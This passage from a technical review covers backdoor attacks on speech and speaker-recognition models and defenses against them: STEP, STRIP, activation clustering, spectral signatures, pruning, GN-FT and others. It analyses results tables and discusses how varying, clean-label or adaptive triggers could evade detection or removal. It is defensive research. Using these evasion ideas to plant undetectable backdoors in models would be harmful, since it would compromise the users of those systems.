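| "Ultrasonic" tone | Fixed | 99.97 | 47.27 | 49.99 | 85.36 | 100.00 |
| Environmental sound | Fixed | 100.00 | 50.14 | 50.00 | 10.34 | 99.85 |
| PBSM (pitch and masked sound) | Partly varying | 91.61 | 49.82 | 50.00 | 16.40 | 97.34 |
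| JingleBack (guitar effects) | Varying | 88.42 | 50.17 | 50.00 | 21.04 | 94.96 |
| EmoBack (emotional prosody) | Varying | 76.56 | 50.16 | 50.01 | 13.02 | 97.65 |
| TrojanRoom (room acoustics) | Varying | 76.23 | 50.44 | 50.01 | 4.77 | 95.67 |
| Average | | 90.39 | 49.56 | 50.01 | 22.82 | 97.92 |

STRIP averages 99.98% on the fixed triggers and 83.2% on the other four. With its threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it would miss about 30% of the emotion and room triggers and flag about 30% of clean recordings. Schoof and colleagues' test did not include fixed triggers as a control. Here, STRIP detected them almost perfectly on the same task, so mixing two voices does not in itself stop STRIP from working on speaker identification.

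Room reverberation consists of many echoes, so it probably does not survive mixing for the same reason as Belluomini's single echo. Chen and colleagues also designed their backdoor to work on only one source class, such as one spoken command. If the reproduction kept that restriction, mixing in another speaker could also deactivate the trigger.

STEP's mixing branch is close to STRIP without probabilities, so comparing the two shows how much a defender loses by seeing only labels. The loss is negligible on the sine tone. On room acoustics, STRIP reached 76.23% and the mixing branch only 58.13%, so STEP's success there comes mainly from its acoustic branch.

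STEP also detects varying triggers less accurately than fixed ones. Its equal error rate is at most 0.51% for the fixed triggers but between 6.78% and 8.47% for the varying ones. At these higher rates, false alarms would far outnumber real detections if triggered recordings were rare.

### Why SCALE-UP and NEO did no better than guessing

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all the pixel values in an image by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum. The image's score is the share of these copies that the model gives the same label as the original. In backdoored models, triggered images kept their labels much more often than clean ones. On small color photographs, the average AUROC was 92.8%. For a trigger with a different pattern in each picture, it was 94.5%, while STRIP did no better than guessing.

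Scaling up a waveform only makes it louder, and many speech models adjust every recording to a standard level before processing it. A recording x and a louder copy 2x then become the same input, so the label never changes. Clean and triggered recordings therefore all get the same score, and the AUROC is 50%.

Wang and colleagues could have checked this explanation with their separate speaker-verification test, because its code did not adjust the level. SCALE-UP scored above 98% in that test, but the trigger was a fixed tone, so it remains unknown whether SCALE-UP can detect varying triggers in speech as it did in images.

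A customer can't switch off the level adjustment inside someone else's model, but amplifying recordings by more than the factors of 1.2 to 2 that Wang and colleagues used might get around it. If the customer amplified a recording until its peaks hit the maximum and flattened, adjusting the level afterward would not restore them. The model might then change its label for clean speech while the trigger kept working.

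NEO has a different weakness. In *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning*, Udeshi, Peng and colleagues (2019) explicitly assumed that a small square could cover the whole trigger. They covered small squares of an image at up to 400 random positions. If covering one square changed the label, they pasted its original contents into other images to see whether their labels changed too. NEO found 76% to 100% of triggered images in three models and falsely flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones.

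The audio version of NEO replaced ten random segments, each a tenth of a second long, with noise of the same loudness. Wang and colleagues say it failed because guitar effects, room acoustics and emotion alter the whole recording, so masking one segment leaves the trigger in the rest. This explanation is convincing for those three triggers, but NEO also failed on the sine tone and the environmental sound, which the researchers describe as localized patterns.

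Too few masks may partly explain NEO's results. If a ten-second recording contains a trigger lasting a tenth of a second, one random mask has about a 1% chance of covering at least half of it, and ten masks have about a 10% chance. No single mask removes a longer trigger. The results are therefore weak evidence of how NEO would perform on short, fixed sounds with hundreds of masks of suitable lengths.

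### TeCo's reversed scores

TeCo's AUROC is far below 50% for six of the seven triggers, so its scores do help distinguish clean from triggered recordings, but in the wrong direction. On room acoustics, its AUROC of 4.77% means that it rated the clean recording as more suspicious in about 95% of pairs. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 95.23%, nearly as good as STEP's.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces TeCo, a detector designed for images. TeCo applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to an image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if none does. It then computes the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

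With five kinds of damage, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 0.49, because the model's accuracy declines at a similar rate under each. An image with a trigger might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, a standard deviation of 2.23, because the trigger disappears under light blur but survives any amount of noise. TeCo flags the image with the larger standard deviation. Its average AUROC on images was about 94%, including attacks whose trigger differed from image to image.

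For speech, Wang and colleagues used five kinds of damage and concluded that these disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers. If a trigger survives everything, the numbers are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the standard deviation is 0, lower than for ordinary speech. But a very fragile trigger that always fails at the lowest severity gives 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, also with a standard deviation of 0, so the reversed AUROC alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

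The high-frequency tone was the exception, with an AUROC of 85.36%. Filtering or resampling can remove such a tone while noise leaves it in place, and TeCo is designed to detect this kind of uneven response. A defender who reversed TeCo would therefore miss this trigger. Flagging scores that are unusually high or low compared with clean recordings might work better, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

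### Other models, verification and a loudspeaker

Wang and colleagues kept STEP's settings the same for other models and retrained only its detectors, on clean recordings.

| Model and task | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| X-vector, speaker identification | 97.92% | 4.54% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, speaker identification | 98.32% | 3.59% |
| X-vector, spoken commands | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional network, spoken commands | 92.6% | 10.6% |
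| Recurrent network, spoken commands | 91.5% | 11.7% |

The STEP paper attributes the weaker results in the last two rows to changing the task and the network together. Changing the task alone made almost no difference to the x-vector results, so the network probably matters more.

The speaker-verification test used a system that accepts a speaker when two voice recordings are similar enough. STEP had an AUROC of 99.8% and an equal error rate of 1.2%. Neural Cleanse cannot assess a model with only two possible outputs, but STEP can because it only checks whether the output changed. Like the SCALE-UP test, this one used only one fixed tone.

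For the loudspeaker test, the researchers played triggered recordings in a meeting room and re-recorded them with three phones. They used ten recordings for each combination of three triggers (the sine tone, the environmental sound and room acoustics) and two tasks, which made 180 re-recordings. On speaker identification, all three triggers worked every time. On spoken commands, the environmental sound always worked, the sine tone worked 90% of the time and room acoustics 93.3%. STEP detected all 175 successful attacks.

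These 175 come from only 60 original recordings, and Wang and colleagues report no results for clean speech played through the same loudspeaker, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. STEP might have reacted partly to the loudspeaker and the room, since a detector trained on clean audiobook recordings could flag any re-recorded speech as unusual.

### Fragile triggers or stubborn ones?

The acoustic branch clearly carries information, but it may not work as Wang and colleagues describe. They say it catches fragile triggers, whose labels change too often.

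The published details suggest the opposite. In its standard form, a linear one-class support vector machine separates the clean recordings from the point where all inputs are zero, then flags whatever falls on the zero side. This suits the mixing branch, where zero means that no label changed. Zero means the same in the acoustic branch, so the rule would flag recordings whose labels are too stable. The description would fit if the researchers' code used 1 for unchanged labels, but their published algorithm uses 1 for changed labels.

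The room trigger also seems fairly robust. On speaker identification, it kept working after a loudspeaker and a second room had altered the sound, and in Chen and colleagues' own tests it still worked more than 99% of the time when filters left only frequencies between 500 and 3,000 Hz.

Wang and colleagues cite the same trigger as an example of fragility, saying that it stops working when the room changes. Chen and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on one room's reverberation worked at most about 42% of the time when tested with reverberation from a clearly different room. But that experiment replaced the first room's echoes with the second's. Playing a triggered recording in a new room, or adding reverberation to it as STEP does, leaves the original echoes in place.

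Publishing how often clean and triggered labels changed under each of the 11 settings would show whether both branches respond to excessive stability. If they do, an attacker has to avoid one kind of anomaly instead of two.

### Poisoning rate, missing tests and informed attackers

All the main results come from models with 20% of their training data poisoned. Schoof and colleagues used only 5% and 10%, and Chen and colleagues needed only 5% or 6% for the room trigger to work well. Heavier poisoning may teach the model to rely more on the trigger, which would make triggered audio easier for the mixing branch to detect. STEP needs to be tested at lower rates, as Guo and colleagues did for SCALE-UP when they lowered the rate to 0.4% on images. SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 95% for triggered images that fooled the model, and above 80% when they included those that didn't.

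It also needs clean recordings that resemble the ones a service receives. A detector trained on audiobooks could flag noisy phone calls as abnormal. A customer may have trouble collecting such recordings and confirming that none of them contain a trigger.

The comparison leaves out generated triggers such as DriNet's because Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that poison data without controlling training. DriNet's patterns work when added to any recording, so the mixing branch might well detect them, but this is a guess.

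The comparison also omits Neural Cleanse, although Chen and colleagues had already tried it on the room trigger. Because their backdoor works on only one source class, they had to search every pair of original and target labels. That takes 90 searches for ten commands and would take 9,900 for 100 speakers, so they tested only the command model. The usual search for a mask and pattern did not converge, so they looked for a small added noise instead. The backdoored model had an anomaly index of 1.94, just under the threshold of 2, compared with 1.31 for a clean model. Lowering the threshold would not have identified the backdoor, because the noise recovered for the true pair was larger than for most other pairs.

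Wang and colleagues did not test STEP against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that evading both branches would be difficult, because a trigger that survives acoustic changes has to pervade the recording and so would tend to dominate mixtures. The room trigger casts some doubt on this, since it survived the loudspeaker test but the mixing branch barely detected it.

Tests on images show that an attacker who controls training can weaken a detector. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give brightened triggered images their correct labels, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 46.7%. This training also made the attack so fragile that a little random noise stopped it. Liu and colleagues tried a similar attack on TeCo, using a different trigger pattern for each image. On one dataset, TeCo's AUROC fell from 86.8% to 59.1%, while attack success fell only from 97.2% to 91.7% and benign accuracy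 from 92.7% to 89.8%. On two others, TeCo's AUROC was still about 91%. An attacker could train a speech model against STEP's mixtures and acoustic changes in the same way, but only an experiment can show how well the attack would still work.

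## Finding poisoned recordings in the training data

STEP and the other run-time detectors check each recording separately. A company that trains its own model can also compare its training recordings with one another before deploying it. Hundreds of poisoned recordings may share a feature that would not stand out in any one of them.

Two widely used methods make this comparison inside a model, because a faint trigger changes the audio much less than a different voice or word does. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs the data back through it, and compares the activations, the numbers that one of its last layers computes for each recording. Training tends to amplify the trigger in these numbers because the trigger reliably predicts the label. Neither method needs any clean recordings.

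### Splitting each class in two

The first method is activation clustering. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a backdoored model reaches the target label in two ways. If the target label is "go", the model responds to the word itself in a genuine clip and to some other word plus the trigger in a poisoned one, so the two kinds of clip should produce different activations.

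The method handles one label at a time, which helps the defender. For the earlier command model, the attacker poisoned about 385 clips, or 1% of the dataset, but all of them are labeled "go". If the ten words are equally common, the poisoned clips make up about 9% of the clips with that label.

For each label, the defender compresses the activations to about ten numbers per recording. The k-means algorithm then splits the recordings into two groups, placing each in the group whose average is closer. It produces two groups even when every recording is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three tests for this.

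The simplest test compares the sizes of the two groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned recordings usually formed a small group of their own. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. The score was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

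The most reliable test was exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes the suspicious group, trains a new model on the rest, and has it label the removed recordings. If they were poisoned, the new model should mostly recognize the words people actually said. The defender then divides the number of recordings that keep their original label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 means the group is probably poisoned.

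Activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of handwritten digit images as clean or poisoned when 10% of the images in each class carried a fixed trigger. Clustering the raw pixels classified only 58.6% correctly. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs or movie reviews.

Exclusionary reclassification could fail in a model with many speakers. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 recordings, two from each of 250 people. The new model identifies 490 of them correctly and gives the other 10 the target label. The ratio is 10/2, or 5, so the group passes even though every label in it is wrong. The test can also fail if some poisoned recordings stay in the training data, because the new model may then learn the backdoor and give the removed recordings the target label.

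### Scoring recordings along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each training example instead of splitting the class. For each label, they find the direction v in which the activations vary most. The score of recording i is

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²,

where hᵢ is its list of activations, h̄ is the average for the label, and v has length 1. The score is the squared distance from the average, measured only along v. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned recordings there could be, removes 1.5 times that many with the highest scores, and trains a new model on the rest.

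Suppose each recording has only two activations, and the label "go" has eight genuine clips and two poisoned ones. The average activations of the ten clips are (1, 0). The clips vary most along the first coordinate, so v is (1, 0) and each clip's score is the squared difference between its first coordinate and 1.

| Clips | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (5, 1), (5, −1) | 16 |
| Genuine | (−2, 0) | 9 |
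| Genuine | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 |
| Genuine | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) | 1 |
| Genuine | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0 |

A defender who expects two poisoned clips removes three, which costs one genuine clip.

The method relies on the poison causing the largest variation. If the second coordinate of the genuine clips were 6 for men's voices and −6 for women's, v would point almost entirely along that coordinate. The genuine clips would then score about 36 and the poisoned ones about 1. Natural variety did not cause this problem when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, perhaps because the model was no longer trained to tell them apart.

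In their main tests, they added 250 or 500 images with a small fixed mark to one class of 5,000 photographs. After removal and retraining, the attack success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of a clean model's. In the worst case, attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2%, even though 57 of 250 poisoned images remained.

### When the trigger varies

Varied triggers could defeat both methods by scattering the activations of the poisoned recordings. Tran and colleagues proved that their method works if the distance between the average clean and average poisoned activations is at least √(6/ε) times the largest standard deviation within either group, where ε is the poisoned share of the class. That is 7.7 standard deviations when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5 when 1% is. The method may still work at shorter distances, but without a guarantee.

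Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned, each poisoned recording lies 8 units from the clean average, and the clean recordings have a variance of 1 in every direction. If all the poison lies in the same direction, it adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 8², or 5.76, to the variance there, which makes the direction easy to find. If the poison is spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, the variance in each rises by only about 0.13. No direction stands out, even though every poisoned recording is still 8 units from the clean average, and k-means has no compact second group to find.

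Varied audio can still produce similar activations. The model has to give all the poisoned recordings the same label, so it may learn one internal feature that means "trigger present". According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), when triggers have a consistent feature, the poisoned examples become more alike internally as the model learns to link that feature to the target label. The phase filter in *GDBACK* changes every waveform differently but is always the same operation, so a model could plausibly represent it as a single feature.

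The poisoned recordings might also become so similar to the target label's genuine recordings that the two groups merge. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that subtle triggers, such as one changed pixel, can leave clean and poisoned images poorly separated.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested how well activation clustering could identify the target labels in traffic-sign models where each image had its own trigger. A trigger made for one image seldom worked on another.

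| Trigger | Target labels found | Flagged labels that were targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96.5% | 88.8% |
| Different for each image | 74.4% | 6.0% |

The method still found most of the targets, but judging by these figures, its false-alarm rate on clean labels rose from about 0.3% to 28%. Scattered poison in the target class would not explain that increase. The attack also trains the model on images with mismatched triggers and correct labels, so that it learns to ignore those triggers. These images may have formed small groups within the clean classes. However, in a plot of another model's activations, the clean and poisoned images of the target class were thoroughly mixed, so this mixing is probably part of the explanation.

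Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for such cases. It measures which features are active together using a table of their products called a Gram matrix. Suppose two features are each active for half of a recording. In clean recordings they are active at different times, so their product is always zero, but in triggered ones they are active at the same time. Each feature's average is the same in both kinds of recording, so only the product reveals the trigger. Beatrix compares these products, and versions that emphasize strong activations, with those of about 30 clean examples per class. On the traffic signs with varied triggers, it found 95.3% of the target labels, and 87.2% of the labels it flagged were targets.

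Ma and colleagues also tested Beatrix on a network that recognized ten spoken commands. The trigger was a fixed 0.05-second burst of noise, so the experiment cannot show whether Beatrix's advantage on varied image triggers extends to varied audio triggers.

### DynamicTrigger

In *The Art of Deception*, Mengara (2024) tested activation clustering on an audio attack called DynamicTrigger. The dataset had 2,500 recordings of five people speaking digits, and the target label was "3". The trigger combined a clapping sound with noise meant to disguise the speaker. Mengara describes six networks but lists results for eight. The attack worked 99% of the time on one network and 100% of the time on the others, and benign accuracy ranged from 74.12% to 99.06%.

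The trigger may vary less than its name suggests. The published algorithm uses one recording of a clap with fixed loudness and frequency settings, so the random noise may be the only part that differs between inputs.

The stated poisoning rate of 0.2% also seems too low for such a successful attack, since it would mean that only four of the 2,000 training recordings were poisoned. The intended rate may have been 0.2, or 20%. The difference matters for the defense test because a group of four would be very hard to find by clustering.

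Mengara ran the defense with and without exclusionary reclassification. Without this step, the defense found the backdoored groups but also raised many false alarms. Adding the step made it miss the backdoored groups. Mengara concludes that the attack is stealthy.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, and the first result partly contradicts it. If the defense found the backdoored groups, the trigger had changed the activations detectably. The second result could mean that enough poison stayed in the training data for the new model to learn the backdoor again. The second test is also unclear, because Mengara describes reclassification as removing or changing neurons, which is not how Chen, Carvalho and colleagues designed it. Mengara reports no detection or false-alarm rates and no comparison with a fixed trigger. At most, the test shows that activation clustering was inconvenient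 to use on this attack.

### Poisoned recordings with correct labels

In the command example, every poisoned clip has the wrong label, so a person can spot the problem by listening to the clip. A speech model trained on other data could also reveal it by giving the clip a different label.

*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that removes this clue. The attack slightly alters recordings that already have the target label, so that a model's internal features for them resemble those of triggered recordings from another class. The model learns to link these features to the target label, so the real trigger later activates the backdoor. That trigger is a sound that a neural network hides differently in each recording. The poisoned training recordings don't contain the trigger, so searching them for it would find nothing.

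Exclusionary reclassification also works poorly when the altered recordings have correct labels. A new model trained without those recordings would probably give most of them their original label, because that label is right, and the test would then mark the whole group as clean.

The paper reports results on seven datasets of spoken commands, speakers and emotions, each with four networks, although its abstract mentions three. At a poisoning rate of 0.8%, the attack worked 85.21% to 93.15% of the time on commands and speakers, and 72.17% to 85.56% of the time on emotions. Accuracy on benign recordings stayed within 1.7 percentage points of a clean model's.

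Huang and colleagues tested defenses only on the spoken digits in AudioMNIST, with two of the networks, ERes2Net and EAT-S. Fine-tuning on clean data for 40 epochs weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Attack success fell from 91.10% to about 60% on ERes2Net and from 93.15% to somewhat above 65% on EAT-S, while benign accuracy stayed above 92%. Pruning lowered attack success and benign accuracy together, so no level of pruning gave both low attack success and high benign accuracy.

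STRIP also did poorly. The entropies of clean and triggered recordings overlapped heavily, although some triggered ones had slightly lower values. This is unsurprising, since STRIP mixes each input with other recordings, which may drown out a faint hidden sound. The attack also targets recordings from a particular source class, while STRIP assumes that a trigger works on any input. Huang and colleagues give no AUROC or miss rate, so it isn't clear how well entropy could still separate triggered recordings from clean ones.

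They also claim strong resistance to spectral signatures, but they report no results for that defense. In their plot of one model's activations, the poisoned recordings form a distinct cluster that overlaps the target class but is slightly offset from it. Spectral signatures can detect an offset group, so the plot gives some reason to doubt the claim. It is weak evidence, though, because the plot was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances.

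The outcome would also depend on what the 0.8% refers to. If it is 0.8% of all 30,000 AudioMNIST recordings, 240 are poisoned (8% of the target class), and Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires a separation of 8.7 standard deviations. If it is 0.8% of the target class, 24 are poisoned, and the required separation is 27.4 standard deviations.

Huang and colleagues did not try one defense that might be a better test. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes it for poisoned images with correct labels. The defense compares each example's label with the labels of the examples whose internal features are most similar. An altered "go" clip would look suspicious if its neighbors were mostly labeled "stop", even though its own label is right.

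### Screening voice accounts

A defender who knows what kind of trigger to expect can look for it in the sound itself. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) did this for the PBSM trigger, which raises the pitch of the speech and adds a short high-pitched signal. The researchers placed the signal at random times, and the raised pitch altered each voice differently, but the trigger always consisted of these two changes.

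Their defense screens whole accounts, each with ten three-second recordings. It first scores the recordings for unusual pitch and high-frequency energy. A neural network then classifies recordings as legitimate, triggered or replaced by an attacker's voice, and a majority vote decides the account's label. In the experiments, 5% of accounts had the trigger, and in another 5% the attacker had replaced half the recordings.

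The first check caught every triggered account. It wrongly flagged 30 legitimate accounts in LibriSpeech and 28 in VoxCeleb, and set aside another 112 and 59 for manual review. The results after the neural network were as follows.

| Dataset | Triggered cases found | Flagged cases that were triggered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 98% | 81% | 4.17% |
| VoxCeleb | 96% | 71% | 11.11% |
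| Both combined | 96% | 73% | 15.22% |

Mohammadi and colleagues compare these attack success rates with rates of 95% to 100% before the defense. That baseline comes from the original PBSM study, which used short spoken commands, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The new rates may also be based on very few accounts. The LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb test sets had 534 and 204 accounts, of which about 27 and 10 would have been triggered. Each rate could reflect a single missed account, since 4.17% is one in 24 and 11.11% is one in nine.

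The defense is also specific to this trigger. The filter in *GDBACK* barely changes the strength of any frequency, so filtered recordings would probably pass the first check. Surprised speech might fail because of its higher pitch, but so might the speech of a legitimate customer who sounded excited.

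## Repairing a poisoned model by pruning and fine-tuning

Screening the training recordings helps only a company that has them. A company that downloaded its model, or discovered the backdoor after training, has to repair the trained model. The usual methods are pruning and fine-tuning on clean data, neither of which requires finding the trigger.

In clean fine-tuning, the defender trains the model further on recordings known to be free of triggers, usually in small steps so that the model keeps what it has learned. The defender hopes this will make the model forget the attacker's rule, but clean recordings don't contradict that rule. For example, training on a clean "stop" with the right label doesn't teach the model to change its answer to a "stop" with a tone.

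### Quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explained more precisely in *Fine-Pruning* why clean fine-tuning can fail. In the networks they studied, a neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, and training changes a neuron's weights only if some input makes its output positive. If the backdoor uses neurons that stay at zero on clean speech, clean fine-tuning doesn't change their weights.

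Pruning targets these neurons. The defender runs clean recordings through the model, measures each neuron's average output and removes neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average. They stop when benign accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

Suppose two backdoored models each have a layer of four neurons with these average outputs:

| Neuron | Clean speech, both models | Triggered speech, model A | Triggered speech, model B |
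|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Models A and B both start with 95% benign accuracy and a 98% attack success rate. Removing neuron 1 changes nothing. Removing neuron 2 cuts attack success in model A to 2% and lowers accuracy by one point. It has no effect in model B, because that backdoor depends on neuron 3 responding unusually strongly. Removing neuron 3 would stop the attack, but accuracy would fall to 70% because the model also needs that neuron to recognize "left" and "yes".

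In fine-pruning, the defender prunes the model first, then fine-tunes it on clean data to recover lost accuracy. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried it on a spoken-digit model with a fixed noise trigger that made it output the next digit up. The attack worked 77% of the time before any repair, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, and 13% after enough pruning to lower accuracy by about four points. After fine-pruning, it worked 2% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was 98.8%, down from 99%.

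Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg then built an attack that produces models like B. The attacker removes the quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and puts the quiet neurons back as decoys. Against this attack, pruning reduced attack success to 13% only with a 55% loss of accuracy, but fine-pruning reduced it to zero. They explain that the backdoor's neurons now respond to clean speech, so clean training can change them. The speech results fit this explanation poorly, because it implies that fine-tuning alone should work better against this attack than against the ordinary one, yet it left attack success at 52%.

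Xiong and colleagues' phase filter and Huang and colleagues' hidden sounds behaved like model B without any decoys. But pruning helped in half the settings that Schoof and colleagues tried with emotional speech.

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* shows the trade-off at several pruning levels. Its backdoor ruins the output of HuBERT, a general speech model that developers adapt to their own tasks, when a siren sounds at any point in a recording. The attack has no target label, so the paper measures the word error rate, the proportion of words the model transcribes wrongly.

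| Neurons removed | Word errors, clean speech | Word errors, with siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

A model without a backdoor got 14.4% of words wrong when the siren was playing, so even the heaviest pruning left much of the damage. It also doubled the errors on clean speech.

### What GN-FT does differently

In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) proposed GN-FT, a repair method specifically for audio. They first removed neurons one at a time from models they had backdoored, to see which served normal recognition, the backdoor, both or neither. Then they compared the neurons' gradients on clean speech.

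The gradient of a weight measures how fast the model's loss changes as that weight changes. A neuron's gradient norm is the square root of the sum of its weights' squared gradients, so a neuron whose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4 has a norm of 5. The larger the norm, the more sensitive the loss is to the neuron's weights. On most of 50 clean recordings, neurons that served the backdoor, alone or along with normal recognition, had larger norms than neurons that served only normal recognition.

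This is the opposite of what Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described, since a neuron that stays at zero has a gradient of zero. If the backdoor's neurons are active on clean speech, pruning the least active neurons will miss them. It is less clear why ordinary fine-tuning also failed in this study. Perhaps the gradients were large for single recordings but pointed in different directions and mostly canceled out over a batch.

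GN-FT fine-tunes the model on clean data with a penalty for steep gradients:

L + λ‖∇L‖.

Here L is the usual loss, ‖∇L‖ is the gradient norm of the whole model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defender doesn't need to know which neurons serve the backdoor. Minimizing this sum directly would take too much computation, so GN-FT approximates it by computing two gradients at each step. The first is the ordinary gradient. The second is the gradient after the weights are temporarily moved a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The update uses 30% of the first and 70% of the second.

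Suppose a model has two weights with gradients of 0.1 and 10. The temporary move changes almost only the second weight, whose gradient might rise to 15 while the first stays at about 0.1. The combined gradients are then about 0.1 and 13.5, so GN-FT changes the second weight 35% more than ordinary fine-tuning does and the first by about the same amount.

### GN-FT on fixed and varying triggers

Zhou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for models that recognize ten words from Speech Commands, with "up" as the target label. The defender had 5% of the clean training data. ResNet and the small CNN are convolutional networks, LSTM is recurrent, and KWT and EAT are transformers. Each cell shows benign accuracy, then attack success.

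| Trigger | Fixed or varying | Network | No defense | Fine-pruning | GN-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio BadNets (block in the spectral features) | Fixed | ResNet | 92.44% / 99.27% | 44.64% / 25.20% | 91.06% / 2.92% |
| | | LSTM | 94.37% / 100% | 81.40% / 82.06% | 85.17% / 3.96% |
| | | Small CNN | 90.12% / 100% | 66.71% / 69.41% | 82.03% / 25.02% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | Fixed | ResNet | 93.68% / 100% | 28.71% / 7.81% | 90.50% / 0.21% |
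| | | LSTM | 94.37% / 100% | 51.42% / 97.21% | 89.94% / 1.85% |
| | | Small CNN | 91.23% / 99.97% | 69.36% / 86.33% | 78.61% / 23.17% |
| DABA (everyday sounds) | Added sound | ResNet | 99.91% / 99.32% | 21.45% / 0.50% | 89.15% / 9.43% |
| | | LSTM | 99.27% / 99.26% | 83.97% / 98.21% | 88.04% / 9.08% |
| FlowMur (generated sound) | Position varies | ResNet | 93.85% / 62.59% | 29.63% / 86.23% | 91.30% / 20.10% |
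| | | LSTM | 92.38% / 75.60% | 62.20% / 34.30% | 86.46% / 33.10% |
| JingleBack (guitar effects) | Varying | ResNet | 92.84% / 97.42% | 33.69% / 5.44% | 89.98% / 15.99% |
| | | LSTM | 93.50% / 99.40% | 75.28% / 86.07% | 85.93% / 6.25% |
| | | Small CNN | 90.38% / 98.88% | 53.65% / 39.36% | 81.02% / 48.32% |
| PBSM (pitch and masked sound) | Partly varying | KWT | 91.47% / 92.20% | 71.41% / 17.17% | 84.41% / 17.30% |
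| | | EAT | 95.60% / 100% | 10.09% / 0% | 94.94% / 2.92% |
| VSVC (converted voice) | Varying | KWT | 91.16% / 99.83% | 71.60% / 23.18% | 84.11% / 15.90% |
| | | EAT | 95.36% / 99.08% | 9.97% / 0% | 95.33% / 2.79% |

The fairest comparison of fixed and varying triggers is between the two fixed triggers and guitar effects on the same three networks. After GN-FT, the guitar effects worked 23.5% of the time on average and the fixed triggers 9.5%. The guitar effects also survived better on each network and in a second test with 30 words. But the choice of network mattered at least as much. GN-FT removed the converted voice almost completely from EAT, while even fixed triggers worked about a quarter of the time on the small CNN.

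Triggers that vary are not always harder to remove than fixed ones. Plain fine-tuning gave the opposite ranking on ResNet, where the two fixed triggers still worked 99% to 100% of the time afterward, but the varying guitar effects worked only 72.19% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues call GN-FT effective against all the attacks, but in the 30-word test it did not reduce FlowMur's success rate on ResNet, which was 41.31% before the repair and 42.40% after it. In the same test, the figures for the ultrasonic tone are identical on ResNet and LSTM, which may be a copying error.

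The fine-pruning results are a weak baseline because they come from one bad setting, and the best setting could do much better. On EAT, fine-pruning reduced the models' accuracy to chance, so the attack success of zero doesn't show that it removed the backdoor. A defender who followed the original stopping rule would have noticed the damage much earlier and pruned less.

### BackdoorMBTI

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first posted in November 2024, compared the same seven defenses on images, text and audio. Its audio model was a small convolutional network trained on all 35 words of Speech Commands, with 10% of the recordings poisoned.

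Five of the defenses are already familiar: STRIP, activation clustering, clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse. The other two are ABL, which picks out suspicious examples during training and makes the model unlearn them, and CLP, which prunes the parts of a network that react most strongly to small changes. STRIP and activation clustering only detect poisoned examples, so they are not in the table. Each cell again shows benign accuracy, then attack success.

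| Data | Trigger | Depends on the input? | No defense | ABL | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CLP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Blended sound | No | 89.64% / 95.64% | 81.12% / 93.52% | 91.02% / 0.26% | 71.93% / 1.26% | 89.64% / 95.64% | Not run |
| Audio | DABA | No | 88.58% / 91.85% | 4.42% / 25.81% | 90.70% / 31.44% | 50.60% / 0.71% | 88.57% / 91.84% | Not run |
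| Audio | Guitar effects | Yes | 89.67% / 93.61% | 27.01% / 99.17% | 90.63% / 1.56% | 66.17% / 5.24% | 89.66% / 93.61% | Not run |
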